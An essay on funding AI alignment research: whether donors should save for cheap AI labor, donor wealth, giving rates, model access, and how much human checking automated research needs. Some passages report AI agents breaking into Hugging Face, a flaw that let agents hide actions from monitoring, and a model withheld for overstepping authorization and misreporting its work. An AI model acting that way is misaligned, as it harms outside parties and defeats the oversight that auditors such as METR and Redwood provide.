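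A larger fall could come if revenue grows more slowly than the companies plan. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, the company would have to cut spending or raise more money, probably on worse terms.

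Taxes on the saver herself matter less. Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, pointed out at Asterisk's event in July 2026 that Americans who donate shares that have risen in value don't pay capital-gains tax on them. Taxes on the companies could matter much more, because voters who had lost their jobs to AI might demand a large part of the profits. A tax that took half of all future profits would turn a twentyfold gain into a tenfold one, which would still leave the saver well off. But a government that took over the companies, perhaps for national security, could leave her with very little, and it would be most likely to do so in a fast takeoff, the period she was saving for.

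### Why the timing of the gains matters

AI shares can be a good investment for a donor even if the market has priced them correctly, because they should pay most when AI labor is most useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI advances fast and AI shares rise to 5.5 times their value, and an 80% chance that it advances slowly and they lose half their value. Their average gain is 50%. Suppose also that an index fund gains 50% in both cases, and that a dollar spent on alignment does five times as much good in the fast case as in the slow one. On average, a dollar invested in AI shares then does as much good as $5.90 spent in the slow case, compared with $2.70 for a dollar invested in the index fund.

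Effective altruists call this mission hedging, and it works less well when everyone does it. If all the other donors hold AI shares, they will have eleven times as much to spend in the fast case as in the slow one. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar in the fast case then does five-elevenths as much good as one in the slow case, instead of five times as much. The AI shares do as much good as $0.90, and the index fund as much as $1.34. A donor who believes Manifund's simple model should therefore consider investing in something other than AI, so that alignment still has funding if AI shares do badly.

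TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a similar worry about the whole field. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, depends on philanthropy. Its $36m grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, but the next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that such groups examine. The article argues that if those shares crashed, the budget for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing it grew stronger.

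Whether that is right depends on the cause of the crash. If AI progress had stalled, the field would have less money but more time. If progress continued while competition or taxes wiped out the profits, the hedge would have failed, leaving the field short of money when the danger was greatest.

### The price of AI labor

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, by the research organization Epoch AI (2025), found that the price per token for a given level of ability was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. If the price of using AI for research fell even at the slowest of these rates, a dollar saved for two years could buy 81 times as much.

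Price per token can exaggerate the savings, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) instead measured the cost of running benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. But the cost of running benchmarks with the best models rose. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the trend in the price of a completed task depends on the period chosen. A saver therefore can't simply extend a past trend to the year she hopes to buy.

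These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the cost of completing a task has several parts:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

The following made-up numbers are for one hard task.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in year 1 | $10 | 2 million | 5% | $400 |
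| Best model in year 2 | $10 | 20 million | 50% | $400 |
| Cheaper model of equal ability in year 3 | $1 | 20 million | 50% | $40 |

Between the second year and the third, the price of a fixed level of ability falls tenfold. A buyer who always wants the best model pays the same for this task in each of the first two years, and in the third year the best model may cost her more than the cheap one. The formula also assumes she can recognize a success. Otherwise she can't stop at the first good answer, and the model that succeeds 5% of the time is almost useless to her.

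During crunch time, the saver will care mostly about the price of using the best model on a hard task. Cheap models will already have done much of the research they are capable of, since anyone can afford them. The remaining problems will be those they couldn't solve, including how to align systems more capable than they are. There is no price trend for a task that no model can do yet, and the first model to succeed may be expensive to use.

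A lot of alignment research is routine, and an older model is good enough to rerun an evaluation or repeat an experiment. Suppose that routine work makes up 80% of a project's bill and that its price falls to a hundredth of what it was in two years, while the price of the rest stays the same. The bill then falls to 20.8% of what it was, so the saver's money goes nearly five times as far, rather than the hundred times she would expect from the price of routine work alone.

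Anthropic's automated researchers cost $22 an hour, so 2,000 hours of their work costs $44,000. The price would have to fall 4.4-fold to reach the $10,000 assumed in the model, which would take less than a year at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found. If the saver always needs the newest AI model and its price doesn't fall, she will still pay $44,000. For saving to break even, a later researcher-year would then have to be worth 7% of one today, rather than 1.6%. That is still a low threshold, if 2,000 hours of Claude's work are worth a year of a good researcher's.

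The saver's hopes for cheap labor and for high returns also conflict. AI companies earn high profits if they can charge much more for AI labor than it costs to provide. If competition keeps prices close to cost, she gets cheap labor but her shares do badly. She can have both only if the companies sell vastly more labor. For the price to fall 25-fold while profits rise tenfold at the same margin, they would have to sell 250 times as much. This could happen if AI takes over a large part of the economy and there are enough chips. OpenAI currently spends more than it earns from sales, so its prices may also have to rise, or fall more slowly, before its shareholders see much profit.

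At least the shares protect her if AI labor turns out to be expensive because the companies have little competition, since she will own part of the ones charging the high prices.

### How much money other donors will have

In a talk, Manifund (2025) put spending on AI safety at $100–500 million a year. Stein-Perlman (2026) estimates that safety nonprofits use about $1 billion a year and expects this to reach about $2 billion by the time donors can sell their Anthropic shares. At current valuations, he expects donors to have nearly $100 billion for AI safety, most of it from Anthropic, though he mentions that another reasonable person puts the total at $40 billion.

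He also estimates that $1 billion a year for eight years would cost about $2 billion in today's money, because donors can invest the money until they need it. This implies that their investments would grow by between 50% and 100% a year. His broader point doesn't depend on that growth. If the investments earned nothing, the eight years would cost $8 billion, a fifth of even the lower estimate.

Estimates for all causes together are larger. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, wrote in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would add $37 billion annually. In July, Berger put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and called 10% "not a crazy assumption", though he said both numbers were highly uncertain. TNW regards his figure of $40 billion a year as essentially a restatement of Ransohoff's,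 so it gives donors little independent confirmation.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who spoke at the same Asterisk event, doubted that the money would move so quickly. In earlier waves of new wealth, he said, the wealthy gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. He particularly dislikes donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but let her choose the charities later, with no deadline. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion. Berger is less worried because they pay out about 20% a year on average. Fortune (2026) puts the figure at around 25%. Reich replied that the averages don't show what individual accounts do, and some may pay out nothing for decades.

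The rate at which donors give matters more than the dispute about how much they have:

| Amount given away each year | From $400 billion for all causes | From $40–100 billion for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1.5%, as in earlier waves | $4–6 billion | $0.4–1.5 billion |
| 5%, the minimum for private foundations | $20 billion | $2–5 billion |
| 10%, as Ransohoff and Berger suggest | $40 billion | $4–10 billion |
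| 20–25%, like donor-advised funds | $80–100 billion | $8–25 billion |

Reich also said the rate might be much higher than in the past, because people who expect AI to end material scarcity within ten or twenty years have good reason to give while charities still need the money. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis also expects this urgency to speed up giving, but he notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

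### When the new money will arrive

Anthropic's share sale has made its donors' wealth easier to value but not yet easy to spend. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Canelakes recalculates this as $144 billion at $87.64. The total includes about $23 billion in shares that employees have pledged, the company's matching gifts, and the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which owns 5% of the company. It excludes the seven cofounders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price. In its filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

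Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The cofounders may have to keep some of theirs until November 2027, four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable for giving anything away.

The fund could also grow faster than an ordinary donor's shares. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50%. If each rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold increase in the company's value would allow five additions and bring the fund to 15% of the company. The fund would then be worth thirty times as much as it is now, while other shareholders' stakes would have grown a little less than tenfold. But the fund may not compete with a donor to alignment. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that Anthropic might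 use the money to soften AI's effects on workers, including by paying some groups directly.

So far, the OpenAI Foundation has given at a rate closer to Reich's expectations than to Berger's. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports from the foundation's tax filing that its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that it awarded about $41 million that year. However, OpenAI completed the restructuring behind that stake only in October. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. That $1 billion is 0.6% of what it owned at the start of the year. Berger suspects that the law will eventually treat it as a private foundation and require it to pay out 5% a year, which would be more than $8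 billion.

Little of this money has gone to alignment. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation's first $100 million in life-science grants went toward preventing and treating diseases. Blockchain News puts the foundation's 2026 grants for AI resilience at over $130 million, but these also cover biological threats, cyberattacks and the protection of young people. According to OpenAI, the part for model safety is meant to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. The share going to alignment could change, since the foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had joined its board.

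### What this means for a saved dollar

With logarithmic returns, falling research prices don't help a saver, so she has to compare the growth of her money with the growth of total spending on AI safety. Suppose AI shares rise tenfold, and her savings rise with them. At the low end, the other donors' $40 billion becomes $400 billion, and they give away 1% of it a year. Together with today's $1 billion, that brings total spending to five times its current level, and her saved dollar is worth twice as much as a dollar spent today. At the high end, the other donors' $100 billion becomes $1 trillion, and they give away 10% of it a year. Total spending is then 101 times its current level, and her saved dollar is worth a tenth as much as a dollar spent today. These figures assume that she can buy what she wants.

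Hundredfold growth would make the crowding worse. The OpenAI Foundation's stake alone would be worth $16.7 trillion, and 5% of that is $835 billion, more than the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. Donors would have to find uses for AI labor on a scale no philanthropist has attempted. Even Stein-Perlman, who is interested in buying AI labor, says it isn't clear that donors could spend $10 billion on it well.

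Other donors' slow giving helps a saver only if they are slow for reasons unrelated to crunch time, such as taxes, indecision or a wish to leave a lasting foundation. If they are also saving for crunch time, they and the saver will all try to spend their money in the same few months. The giving rate that matters to her is the one in the year she plans to buy, and low rates today leave other donors with more money to spend that year.

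Most of the new donors won't have cash to give until the spring of 2027. Berger told the Asterisk audience that people who have money now should probably spend it faster. They can fill the most urgent gaps before the larger sums arrive, after which fewer such gaps may be left.

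## Whether outside buyers will get the best AI systems

A saver could have plenty of money during crunch time and still be unable to buy good AI labor. The model used a placeholder of 50% for the chance that she could buy it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the leading company might refuse to sell its best system to outside buyers, or might charge more than they can afford.

A company can hold back its best system without leaving the market. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, the leading company uses its best systems for its own research and sells weaker ones that are just good enough to beat its competitors' products. Customers would see the products improve but might not know how far ahead the internal systems were. Companies now publish benchmark scores when they release a model, so buyers don't learn how unreleased models perform. Cotra would like companies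 to publish their best internal scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months.

Price is a problem because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to do its own research. Once AI systems do most of that research, an hour of computing could bring the company's next AI system closer, and the company won't sell the hour for less than that progress is worth to it. Suppose this raised the price of an AI researcher-year from the $10,000 assumed in the model to $100,000. Our funder's $10 million, after growing to $50 million, would then buy 500 researcher-years instead of 5,000. For saving to break even, a later researcher-year would have to be worth 16% of one today, rather than 1.6%.

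### Why access may start out good and get worse

Cotra is betting that anyone who can afford AI labor at the start of crunch time will be able to buy it. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another. None of them seems to have much protection against competitors, so a company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers and revenue to one that didn't. Its investors want that revenue, and the chief executive could hardly reassure them by saying that the company had a secret superintelligence, because word would get out.

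She is much less sure about what happens next. If two companies follow the same path, the leader's proportional advantage stays the same when progress is steady but grows when progress keeps accelerating. Suppose one company is a month ahead of another, and the ability of its systems doubles in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, and so on. Its systems are 8% better than its competitor's at first, 17% better after six months, 67% better after ten and a half months, and more than twice as good about three weeks after that.

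A company with that much of a lead has more to gain and less to lose by keeping its systems secret. Cotra thinks it might hope to become as powerful as a government. She calls this strategy very evil but doesn't rule out a company trying it.

The example assumes that the second company learns nothing from the first. In practice, researchers change jobs and companies copy one another's methods, which would narrow the gap. Ord's doubts about growth this fast apply here too. Still, a saver will probably have the best access early in crunch time, which may not be when she needs it most. Some people expect the greatest danger to come from systems somewhat smarter than humans, because by then companies may have automated capabilities research much further than safety research.

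### How access worked in 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra fits Cotra's expectation of an open market. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company gave the model to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant the head start to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to a funder, even if crunch time lasted only twelve months.

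However, ordinary customers didn't get all of the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Most alignment research doesn't need them, but some does. For example, researchers testing whether an AI agent could break out of the software that contains it need a model that is allowed to try.

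In June, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off access to a model it wanted to sell. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked every customer from both. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the order rested on a minor way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

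Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days. That is about 5% of a twelve-month crunch time, and customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime. But nobody knew in advance how long the order would last. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new safety filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company passes these requests to an older model. Mythos 5 returned only for US organizations that the government had approved.

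The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users. Funders who are based outside the United States, or whose grantees are, therefore run a greater risk of losing access. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so similar orders could slow safety research inside AI companies too.

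Computing power was also scarce that summer. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its standard subscriptions on 8 July and charge for each use, at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. An engineer at the company said the model would return to the subscriptions when "capacity allows". After complaints, Anthropic gave subscribers until 12 July. Customers who paid per use could still use the model after that, so the shortage would not yet have stopped a well-funded saver.

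OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a different cause. The company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to keep a valuable model for itself, but the effect on outside buyers was the same: they had to keep using GPT-6 Astra until November. A company that is worried about safety may sell less, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety is the real reason.

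The training pause that autumn affected OpenAI's own researchers too. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. A pause like this delays the next model for everyone, so it doesn't widen the gap between the models the company can use and the ones it sells, and may even narrow it.

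The best evidence for Cotra's view came on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was the first model the company had sold to the public that met its "High" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI was selling AI research labor and lowering the price, days before its main competitor's shares began trading. OpenAI also tightened the limits on the model's help with cybersecurity, and admitted that it is less useful than the old model even for permitted cybersecurity work.

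In all these cases, several companies were closely matched and wanted revenue. The events of 2026 don't show what a company would do if it were far ahead. The model's 50% chance that outside buyers get access therefore looks too low for the start of crunch time and could be much too high for the end.

### Ways to protect access

Cotra suggests holding shares in Nvidia or other companies whose value rises with demand for computing. This protects a saver only partly against high prices, and not at all against a refusal to sell. If computing becomes ten times as expensive and the shares triple, the saver can afford three-tenths of what she had planned to buy. The shares may well rise less than the price of computing, because a sudden shortage mostly benefits whoever already owns chips, and a chip maker can sell only as many new ones as its factories can produce.

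The saver could own the chips herself. Cotra suggests renting them to businesses in normal times and switching them to alignment research during crunch time. The saver would then have a fixed amount of computing power whatever the market price. But chips go out of date within a few years, and she would need a building, electricity and staff to run them, or a company to run them for her.

The chips would also be of little use without a good model. Some AI companies let others run their models. Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI sells Astra through Amazon's. But these cloud providers are huge companies with large security teams. A developer afraid of theft is unlikely to copy its best model onto a foundation's servers. It might agree to take control of the foundation's chips and run the model on them itself, but the foundation would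 still depend on a contract.

A funder who owns no chips could also sign a contract to pay now for a set amount of AI labor in a year of her choice. A promise of the best model on sale would be worth little if the company stopped selling its best model. She would need a promise of the best model the company uses for its own research, which it may refuse or charge a lot for. The company could also break the contract and pay damages if the computing power became worth more than the damages. And no contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June, when the company had to obey the government. Still, a funder will probably get better terms now, while the companies are competing for customers, than once one of them has a long lead.

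Once a saver has a copy of an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Researchers can also look inside them and change them, which interpretability work often requires. With her own chips and an open-weight model, a saver could be sure of doing at least the routine research for which an older model is good enough.

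A four-month delay for open-weight models is short at today's pace but might not be during crunch time. If AI progressed ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, those models would be behind by as much progress as now takes more than three years. The delay would shrink if their developers sped up equally, but they would need similar amounts of computing power. These developers might also stop publishing their best models, for the same reasons that could lead other companies to stop selling theirs.

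None of these hedges would have given a buyer access to the most restricted systems of 2026. Companies and the government gave organizations they trusted access to Mythos 5 and Astra's full cybersecurity abilities, and other buyers couldn't have gained access by offering more money. A safety group with a record of careful work might get access that a richer newcomer couldn't. Building that record takes years, so a funder who worries about being refused access has a reason to support such groups now.

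### What the companies will do with their own AI labor

The value of outside money also depends on how much safety work the companies do themselves. Cotra thinks that if their plan to use AI for safety fails, the most likely reason is that they never moved much AI labor to safety work. With competitors close behind, each company would be under great pressure to keep improving its models. She suggests that a company with AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people might have only 100 of them working on safety. That could still be more than it had before, but it would be very little given how fast everything else was moving.

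The contribution of our funder's 5,000 researcher-years would depend heavily on the share the company chose. The last column uses the simple model in which every doubling of safety research does the same amount of good.

| Share of the company's AI labor spent on safety | Company's safety research, in researcher-years | Doublings added by the funder's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.6 |
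| 10% | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.1 |

Her money does about forty times as much good in the first case as in the last. But Cotra's figure of 100,000 researcher-years may be far too low. At $10,000 each, they would cost $1 billion, and OpenAI's forecasts of its revenue and losses imply that it will spend about $145 billion in 2027. If the company had a hundred times that much AI labor, even 0.1% of it would be 10,000 researcher-years, and the funder would increase that by only half. All donors together would also spend little compared with the companies. If they spent $10 billion on AI safety in a year, that would be about 7% of OpenAI's forecast spending for 2027.

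The companies most careless about safety may be the least willing to sell a funder the AI labor to make up for it, because they want their chips for the race. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the careless case, she has a 20% chance of being able to buy, and a later researcher-year is worth 10% of one today. In the careful case, she has an 80% chance, but a later researcher-year is worth only 1% of one today. If she put the average chance and the average value into the model's formula, she would find that saving does 3.4 times as much good as direct work, but calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives 1.75 times.

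She can't tell much from the companies' promises about which case to expect. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power is the clearest of these promises, but Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the alignment team never got close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

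The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had at the start is less than 1% of what it has three years later. To be useful, a pledge would have to cover a share of whatever computing power the company has at the time, and outsiders would need a way to check it.

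More recent commitments don't do this. Anthropic has promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research, without giving a number. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI has added a 20% computing overhead for safety monitoring. This overhead is large, and it may prevent harm by catching agents that misbehave. But the compute is used to monitor current models, not to research how to align the next ones, so it doesn't fulfill the old pledge.

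Cotra would rather see companies raise the safety share of their AI labor gradually as the systems improve, because a large corporation will find it hard to make one enormous change during crunch time. She would also like them to report honestly how they divide their staff and AI labor between safety and capabilities. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the companies could agree to spend half their computing power on safety, so that none would fall behind. She thought this would run into antitrust law. Governments could require it instead, but they would have to define safety research and employ inspectors with the technical knowledge to check each team's work.

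Even if the companies spend generously, donors can still pay for work that a company can't credibly do for itself. In October 2026 the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

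## How much human direction and checking the work needs

Suppose a funder pays AI systems to find a way to catch language models that lie. People have to choose lying as the problem to work on, design a test that can tell a lying model from a mistaken one, and check the result when the systems report a method that works. If checking can't settle whether the method works, people also have to decide how far to trust the systems that produced it.

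By late 2026, AI systems were very good at finding solutions once people supplied the problem and the test, and they could do part of the checking. They were much worse at judging whether their own research was worth pursuing, and people still had to decide whether to trust the systems.

### Why a score is easier to automate than a judgment

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how easily people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, because experts will agree on whether the code works. Deciding what the experiment implies about a future AI system is a fuzzy task, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they used. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

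When a task has a score, a computer can check each attempt at little cost. An AI system can then try hundreds of methods and keep the best, and its developer can use the score to train it. Without a score, a person has to spend time checking each attempt. The developer could train the system on people's opinions instead, but it would then learn to produce work that people approve of, and its remaining mistakes would tend to be ones people miss.

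Alignment researchers most want to know whether a powerful system would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance. They use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then someone has to judge how much these reveal about the real system. Improving a model's coding is easier, because a company can measure how well the model writes code.

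Someone also has to combine the evidence into a decision. Ten studies of a new system might each have a 10% chance of failing to detect that the system is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make them all fail, the chance that all ten fail is at least 5%. Anyone who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident in the overall conclusion, even though each study's own estimate of its uncertainty was correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share their training and can produce far more studies than people can compare.

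Other sciences often recover from bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. But in alignment, a company that wrongly judged a system safe might deploy it before anyone found the mistake.

### Ten problems with scores

Some alignment problems can be scored usefully. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, it used a small open-weight model and three to five benchmarks. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to retrain the model to reduce the failure, sharing their results.

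Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The program combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

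The AI researchers made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. But when the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. So the result depended on people choosing several tests that measured the same failure in different ways.

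Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. All of them had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers were paid $150.

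Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI researchers tested roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, so luck inflated the winning score. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none improved the safety score without harming the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labor in which a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine them.

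Human guidance added little once people had defined the problem. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the AI researchers choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, but both had read the same human research. For example, on the problem of models agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of the AI researchers' methods belonged to one family that built on a published paper.

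The August blog post about the work had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". This is more accurate because the method works only where a test exists.

### Who designs the tests

Cotton-Barratt points out that researchers usually design their benchmarks alongside their experiments, and that designing the benchmarks is often the hardest part of the work. He nevertheless groups benchmark design with conceptual research, because he can easily imagine AI systems automating the rest of experimental research without it. Funders who expect experiments to become cheap therefore shouldn't assume that benchmarks will too.

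AI systems may take over some of this work. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. They also suggest training a model to forecast the next AI system's failures from the behavior of earlier versions, so that people know what to test for. These are only proposals, and a forecast based on past systems could miss a failure that first appears in a much more capable one.

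Automating test design is also riskier than automating the search for solutions. A hidden flaw in one AI-proposed method spoils only that method, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an AI-written test has a hidden flaw, every method that later systems optimize against it may inherit the flaw. A month of human checking therefore protects much more research when it is spent on a widely used test than on individual results.

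### Two questions without scores

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on research without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model expects. For each question, an AI agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

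Both agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main failing was giving up on good ideas too soon. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, on small or hand-picked datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the faults human graders later found. But the reviewers mixed fatal problems with minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again.

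Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. One grader, Africa, had already predicted that AI would be slow to take over choosing research directions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failings, so it is less likely that one model or its software caused them. But OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models within weeks, and nobody has published the same test on those.

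Experts also find it hard to predict which parts of research AI will manage. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nearly all who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would be good enough for at least a weak acceptance.

OpenAI's experience with its own agents falls between the two experiments. In September, it reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations and fixed problems, and did little high-level planning. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher OpenAI hopes to build next would set its own research questions, so the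 company expects to let AI choose some of the problems too.

The figure doesn't show how long the interventions took, which matters a great deal to a funder. If a task would take a person six hours and she steps in for ten minutes, she can direct 36 times as much work as she could do herself. If she steps in for an hour, she can direct only six times as much. The 20 researcher-years per person assumed in the model correspond to 18 minutes of attention for each six-hour task. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, which took up someone's time too because the failures had to be noticed.

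### When work piles up for review

Software companies have already seen AI increase output faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose chief technology officer asked the engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the average developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as before he made the request.

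The whole company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took on more of the work, and their share rose from about 19% to 84%.

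So far, the company's code quality doesn't seem to have dropped. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and soon after merging AI-written code, they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature. These measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had many new projects and unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may gain less.

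Thin review would probably harm research more than it harms software. A company can run automated tests on new code before customers use it and withdraw any change that causes trouble, but a false alignment result may cause no visible trouble until people rely on it. Expert review of research is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

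Reviewers are also losing a shortcut. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat a long, polished paper as a sign of careful work, but AI has made such papers easy to produce. He thinks reviewers should mostly ignore the writing, which would leave them with the harder job of judging the method and the evidence.

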